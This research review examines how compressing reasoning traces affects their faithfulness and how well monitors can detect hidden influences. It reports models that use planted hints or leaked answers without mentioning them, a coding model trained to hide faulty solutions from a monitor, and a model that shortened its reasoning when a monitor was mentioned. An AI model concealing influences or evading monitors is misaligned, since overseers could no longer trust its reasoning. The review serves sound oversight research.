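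People's preferences can also mislead. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) inserted errors into reasoning presented in six formats. Their 50 participants preferred formats with a plan or a list of subproblems, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step traces. A developer who wants people to check a model's work should therefore measure how many errors they find instead of relying on their ratings.

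### Comparing a summary with its source

A reader who has both a trace and its summary can judge directly whether the summary is faithful. Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for part of their training data in *R3*. R3 is a family of reward models, which grade other models' answers. An R3 model receives a task, one or two answers and a scoring guide, then writes its reasoning, a short explanation and a score.

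DeepSeek-R1 produced reasoning and scores for 20,000 examples. About a fifth of the traces were too long or repetitive. When a target exceeded 4,096 tokens, GPT-4.1 mini shortened its trace. It was told to remove redundant loops but keep the tone, style and order of thought, so the result still reads like a trace. The researchers then discarded examples with a wrong score, which left about 14,000. For a smaller set of about 4,000, they also removed examples that a small model could grade correctly five times out of five without reasoning.

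In R3, five of the researchers compared shortened traces with the originals and scored them from 1 to 3. A score of 3 means the summary keeps all the necessary reasoning, 2 means it has only minor omissions, and 1 means it omits key reasoning or introduces incorrect logic. The average score over 84 examples was 2.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5. R3 calls this faithfulness, but it is fidelity as this report uses the term.

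The check is reasonable evidence that most of the shortened traces kept the main steps, but there were some serious failures that the average doesn't show. One annotator's 20 scores average 2.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so three or four of those summaries must have received the lowest score. The annotators had also built the dataset, and each example apparently had only one annotator, so there is no measure of how well they agreed.

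Even a perfect score wouldn't show why R1 gave its grades. When R1 compared two answers, the better one came first about as often as second. The researchers removed R1's wrong scores, and the shares that remained imply that it was right about 87% of the time when the better answer came first, but only 73% when it came second. Unless those comparisons were harder, R1 leaned towards the first answer. Its traces probably justified these choices by the answers' merits, and a summary that repeated those reasons would still earn a 3. The correctness filter removes the cases where this bias led to a wrong score but keeps those where it favoured the better answer.

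The check also can't show whether shortening the traces affected what the R3 models learned, because Anugraha and colleagues did not train a version on the unshortened traces. They did try removing the reasoning entirely, which lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of grading, from 83.5% to 71.2%. Removing only the short explanation lowered it to 83.1%. The model evidently learned a lot from the shortened reasoning.

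## Shorter reasoning and what a monitor can detect

In the quiz with the leaked answer key, a summariser could easily drop a sentence showing that the model used the key. A student trained on many such summaries might then leave similar sentences out of its own reasoning. This worries developers who use a second model, called a monitor, to check traces for misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a given influence on the model's behaviour by reading its reasoning.

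According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. But the system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, reports that the model was substantially less monitorable than earlier models. It also reports that in one evaluation, just mentioning a monitor could make the model shorten its reasoning.

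### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test whether a trace discloses an influence by introducing the influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches its answer to that option, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an early test of this kind on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata containing the answer, and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. On average, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1 did so in 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

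The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity didn't cause the omissions. The difference may arise because arguing for the hinted option takes more words than citing the hint. Reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and programming problems made traces mention the hint more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models did so more than 99% of the time and in most settings mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Anthropic cautions that its quiz questions didn't require written reasoning. On a harder task, a model might have to write down what it relies on.

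Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any account in words omits much of the model's computation. They sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to almost 90% at 16 samples for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. Extra samples barely raised it when the hint was in metadata or visual marks. The objection weakens the case that such traces are false, but it is less helpful to someone monitoring a model, who normally has only one trace and can't see the hint in it whether the trace is incomplete or unfaithful.

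### Hints that appear only in the trace

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the hint test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A companion paper from March 2026, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compares each trace with the answer text that follows it. Young selected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested, and searched both texts for words related to the hint.

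| Where the hint appears | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The 55.4% is a share of all 10,506 cases, including those where the trace doesn't mention the hint. Among the 9,222 cases where the trace mentions it, the answer leaves it out 63.1% of the time. The models differ greatly. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in the trace but not the answer in 19.6% of its cases.

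The keyword search may exaggerate the gap. Its keywords include "source", "pattern", "consistent" and "evaluation", which are common in ordinary reasoning, and a trace of several thousand tokens is more likely than a short answer to contain one by chance. The word "professor" is a more reliable sign. When the hint was a professor's opinion, both texts mentioned it in 58.8% of cases and only the trace did in 38.7%, so a sizeable gap remains.

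A developer who trains on the teacher's closing explanation would therefore find answer text a poor source of examples of disclosure. This matters only if the training prompts contain influences worth disclosing, such as leaked keys or users' opinions.

### Three ways to reward brevity

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) measured what happens when training shortens the reasoning trace. The training used reinforcement learning, with no summaries or other target texts. The models attempted 2,223 competition mathematics problems and received rewards that depended on correctness and length.

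The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think, each with three methods. ThinkPrune cuts off every attempt at a fixed limit, here 3,000 or 4,000 tokens, and rewards a correct answer only if it comes before the cut, so shortening an attempt that already fits within the limit doesn't increase its reward.

L1 puts a target length $b$ in the prompt and penalises deviations from it in either direction. An attempt of $n$ tokens earns

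$$\mathbf{1}(\text{correct}) - \alpha\,|b - n|$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tested each L1 model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

The group length penalty, or GLP, compares attempts at the same problem. A correct attempt earns the usual reward plus a bonus proportional to

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

where $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest attempts. If these are 400 and 1,200 tokens, a correct attempt of 600 tokens has $\lambda = 0.25$ and the longest has −0.5. A wrong attempt can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

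### Predicting the model's next answer

Since nobody can directly observe what produced an answer, Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by how much a trace helps predict the model's behaviour on related questions. In six of their seven tasks, the model predicts an outcome from a description of a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes. In the seventh, it chooses whom a self-driving car should spare.

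Another model, the predictor, sees one question with the original model's answer and guesses how that model will answer a similar question. It does this once without the trace and once with it. If its accuracy is $a_{\text{no}}$ without the trace and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

For the original Qwen3-8B, three predictors averaged 68.30% accuracy without the trace and 77.76% with it. The gain is 9.46 points out of a possible 31.70, so NSG is 29.8%, meaning that the traces removed about 30% of the predictors' errors.

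After GLP training, Qwen3-8B's traces were 65% shorter. The accuracies were 68.43% and 78.88%, which gives an NSG of 33.1%. The 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so it is safer to conclude that faithfulness did not fall. The table shows NSG in percent for every setting.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 |
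| GLP | 33.1 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.3 |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3 | 26.4 | 20.3 |

NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings with training. Shorter traces don't explain the pattern well. The L1 model based on Olmo scored lowest with the longest target, when its traces were nearly three times as long as those of Qwen3-8B after GLP.

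The main reason for the decline is that the trained models answered less consistently. If a model gives different answers to the same question, no trace can make it fully predictable. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and calculated the NSG of an ideal predictor that always guesses the most common one. For Qwen3-4B, this ceiling fell from 64.0% to 49.2% after GLP training. The original model scored about 51% of its ceiling, and 51% of the 14.8-point drop is 7.6 points. Inconsistency therefore accounts for roughly 80% of the 9.6 points the model lost. By the same calculation, it accounts for more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings. Across all 15 settings, changes in NSG correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and less strongly with changes in length (0.46).

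On the diabetes task, for example, the original Olmo model answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. With L1 and a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. It still treated glucose as the main factor in its traces, but NSG fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

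It is debatable whether this is a loss of faithfulness. A trace could accurately describe how the model reached one answer and still be a bad guide to its next attempt, which may go differently. This is a real loss for someone who wants to predict what the model will do, but it is weaker evidence about whether brevity removed anything from the trace.

A smaller part of the loss seems to come from the traces. When the second question led the model to change its answer, the original traces already misled the predictors slightly, and training lowered their accuracy by another three to eight points in 10 of the 15 settings. In one case, the original Olmo model answered no for one patient and yes for another who differed only in genetic risk. In its first trace, the model had set genetic risk aside and based its answer on glucose, so all three predictors predicted a second no. Minor factors that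 tip a close decision are easy to leave out of a trace, and training for brevity apparently made this worse.

### Can a monitor still detect the cue?

The second half of the experiment used planted cues, as in the hint tests. In the sycophancy test, a model helps a user with a decision, and the context reveals the user's views. These appear either in a short profile or indirectly, through material such as emails or browsing history. In the medical test, a sentence added to an exam question attributes a wrong answer to most colleagues or most doctors. A DeepSeek model reads only the trace and judges whether the cue influenced the answer.

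Some cued answers would have occurred without the cue, so simply counting detections would be misleading. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a score called g-mean², which Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of attempts that end in the cued answer with and without the cue. At least a fraction $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of the cued answers are then due to the cue. If the monitor flags a share $d$ of the cued answers,

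$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{R}\right)\sqrt{s_0\,s_1}$$

where $s_0$ is the share of traces without the cue that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, and $s_1$ is the same share for traces with the cue but a different answer. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

Suppose a model gives the cued answer in 60% of attempts with the cue and in 15% without it. Then $R$ is 0.75. If the monitor flags 60% of the cued answers, the first factor is $0.6/0.75 = 0.8$. With $s_0$ and $s_1$ both at 0.95, the score is 0.76.

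Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Be Monitored* that this first factor is a best case. In the example, the cue caused 75% of the answers. If all the flagged answers are among them, the monitor caught 80% of the answers the cue caused. But if the flags also cover all of the other 25%, it caught only 35 of every 75, or 47%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report only the best case, so the true detection rates may be lower than their scores suggest.

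On sycophancy, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still began by summarizing the user's profile and related the answer to it. Training didn't make the models more sycophantic.

In the medical test, most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with a target of 512 tokens, which lowered every model's score by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The size of the drop depended more on how much training had shortened the traces than on their final length. Olmo trained with this target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but Olmo scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. The 512-token target also lowered each model's MATH500 score by 20 to 24 points, so a developer would have good reason to avoid it anyway.

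The shortened traces obscured the cue in two ways. With the 512-token target, Qwen3-8B's traces left out the cue in 40% of the cued answers, up from 6%. In one case, the cue named the wrong drug for a patient with a dangerous reaction to anaesthesia or medication. The original model cited the cue as its reason, while the shortened trace gave a medical argument for the same drug. Qwen3-4B's traces more often kept the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had already reached. This happened in 37% of cued answers, up from 11%. Under the monitor's instructions, this counts as no detected influence, although a person reading the trace could still see the cue and become suspicious.

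The score can also stay stable while cues influence the model more, because it measures only how well a monitor detects that influence. On the medical questions, citing what most doctors diagnose raised the share of Olmo's attempts that gave the cued answer by 25 percentage points before training and by 39 after GLP.

### Length and content

Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite two earlier studies of length penalties with different results. MacDermott and colleagues found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although some models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks.

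Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, found a decline in a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. A judge model rated each trace from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the reasoning behind the output and whether a person could follow it, and the researchers combined the two ratings. On graduate-level science questions, 200 steps of training with a length penalty lowered the average combined score from 3.794 to 3.480. This score measures how complete and clear a trace looks, not whether a monitor can find a planted cue, so it can fall even when monitors detect cues as well as before.

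They then trained the shortened model to write traces that reveal more about its output. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ traces $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each followed by an output. The reward for the pair $(z_i, o_i)$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are four traces, and a one-token output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is $\log(0.8/0.35) \approx 0.83$. A trace that would fit any output equally well earns nothing. A second term limits how far the model can change which outputs follow from a given trace, which discourages it from inventing a private code. This training recovered 56% of the lost score, to about 3.66, and kept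 80% of the savings in tokens.

A further test separates the effect of length from that of content. Anwar and colleagues took a programming model that had learned to pass the visible tests with faulty code and to hide this from a monitor, which caught 1.4% of the faulty solutions. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4%. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for writing more, the traces reached nearly the same average length, but the monitor caught 3.9%.

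Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, draw a similar theoretical distinction between the earlier steps that a step logically needs and the ones the model actually relies on to write it. A short trace can still depend on something it doesn't show, and a trace that takes a long detour can report it faithfully.

### Fine-tuning on summaries

No published experiment appears to have compared how often a student trained on full traces and one trained on summaries of those traces disclose a hint. The closest studies didn't test disclosure. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, found that methods for compressing reasoning often make models less safe, more prone to hallucination or less reliable across languages. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* includes fine-tuning on concise summaries and measures whether the model still writes a trace at all.

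Other studies compare models fine-tuned on traces with models that had none. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning on 512 expert traces before reinforcement learning made a verifier much better at confirming the answer from the reasoning alone, with a final score of about 0.75, compared with less than 0.1 without the traces. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that fine-tuning on explicit traces made a Llama model's steps support its answers better. However, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that distillation on medical traces improved a student's answers but made its individual steps less factually reliable. None of these results shows whether a student mentions an influence that doesn't belong in a proper argument, such as a leaked answer key.

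Fu and colleagues provide the most useful evidence, because they fine-tuned models on traces written to disclose the influence of cues in the prompt. They privately instructed a copy of each model to explain how it used or rejected a cue, screened the resulting traces, and trained the original model to produce them without the instructions. They tested three models on 12 tasks with three monitors. G-mean²-style scores rose by 2 to 19 points out of 100 across all nine combinations of model and monitor, and they also rose in all nine when the researchers used the worst case for detection instead of the best. Supervised targets can therefore teach disclosure. However, Fu and colleagues did not vary the length of the targets, and they caution that higher scores don't prove greater faithfulness.

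Some conclusions from the reinforcement-learning experiments probably apply to summaries too. Even a short summary has room for a sentence mentioning an influence. A developer could tell the summariser to keep any statement about where the answer came from, and Fu and colleagues' results suggest that a student would learn from such statements. A student's answers can probably also become less consistent after fine-tuning, which would make its traces worse predictors, but checking this would require a comparison with a student trained on full traces.

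The reassuring result on sycophancy is harder to apply to training on summaries. In reinforcement learning, the models already tended to disclose some things and not others, and the reward didn't specify which sentences to cut. With summaries, the summariser determines what the student learns to leave out. If a training prompt contains a leaked key and the summary omits it, the loss directly trains the student to use the key without mentioning it.

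The correctness filter may add to this problem, since it keeps a cued trace only if the cue led to the right answer. Young's *Lie to Me* cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other teachers behave similarly, the filter favours traces that don't mention their cues, and even an accurate summary of those traces would omit the cue.

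Thresholds for safe compression don't transfer either. Judging by the medical test, cuts as deep as those in Griot and colleagues' experiment are a reason for concern. But that test used models that had learned to shorten their own reasoning on mathematics problems, and summaries written to preserve disclosures could give quite different results.

Supervised training can also teach the student to ignore its own written steps. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small networks on chains such as "2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96", with arithmetic modulo 97. In some examples, they replaced the intermediate result (18 here) with a random number but kept the right final answer. When such errors were rare, the networks calculated the answer from the written step. Above a certain error rate, the networks worked out the answer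 directly from the question, and changing the written step barely affected it.

Summaries that contain errors but end in a verified answer have the same structure. Griot and colleagues' audit found few faulty summaries, and Wang and colleagues' networks were less likely to skip the step when the question was much harder than the step. The risk is therefore probably small for difficult problems with accurate summaries. It is greater when the prompt contains an easy route to the answer, such as the leaked key.

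Kopiczko and colleagues placed the summary outside the reasoning block, which preserved their 4B student's wording. This placement might preserve a student's existing disclosure habits too. But their student also reasoned much more briefly, and they did not test whether it would still mention a planted cue.
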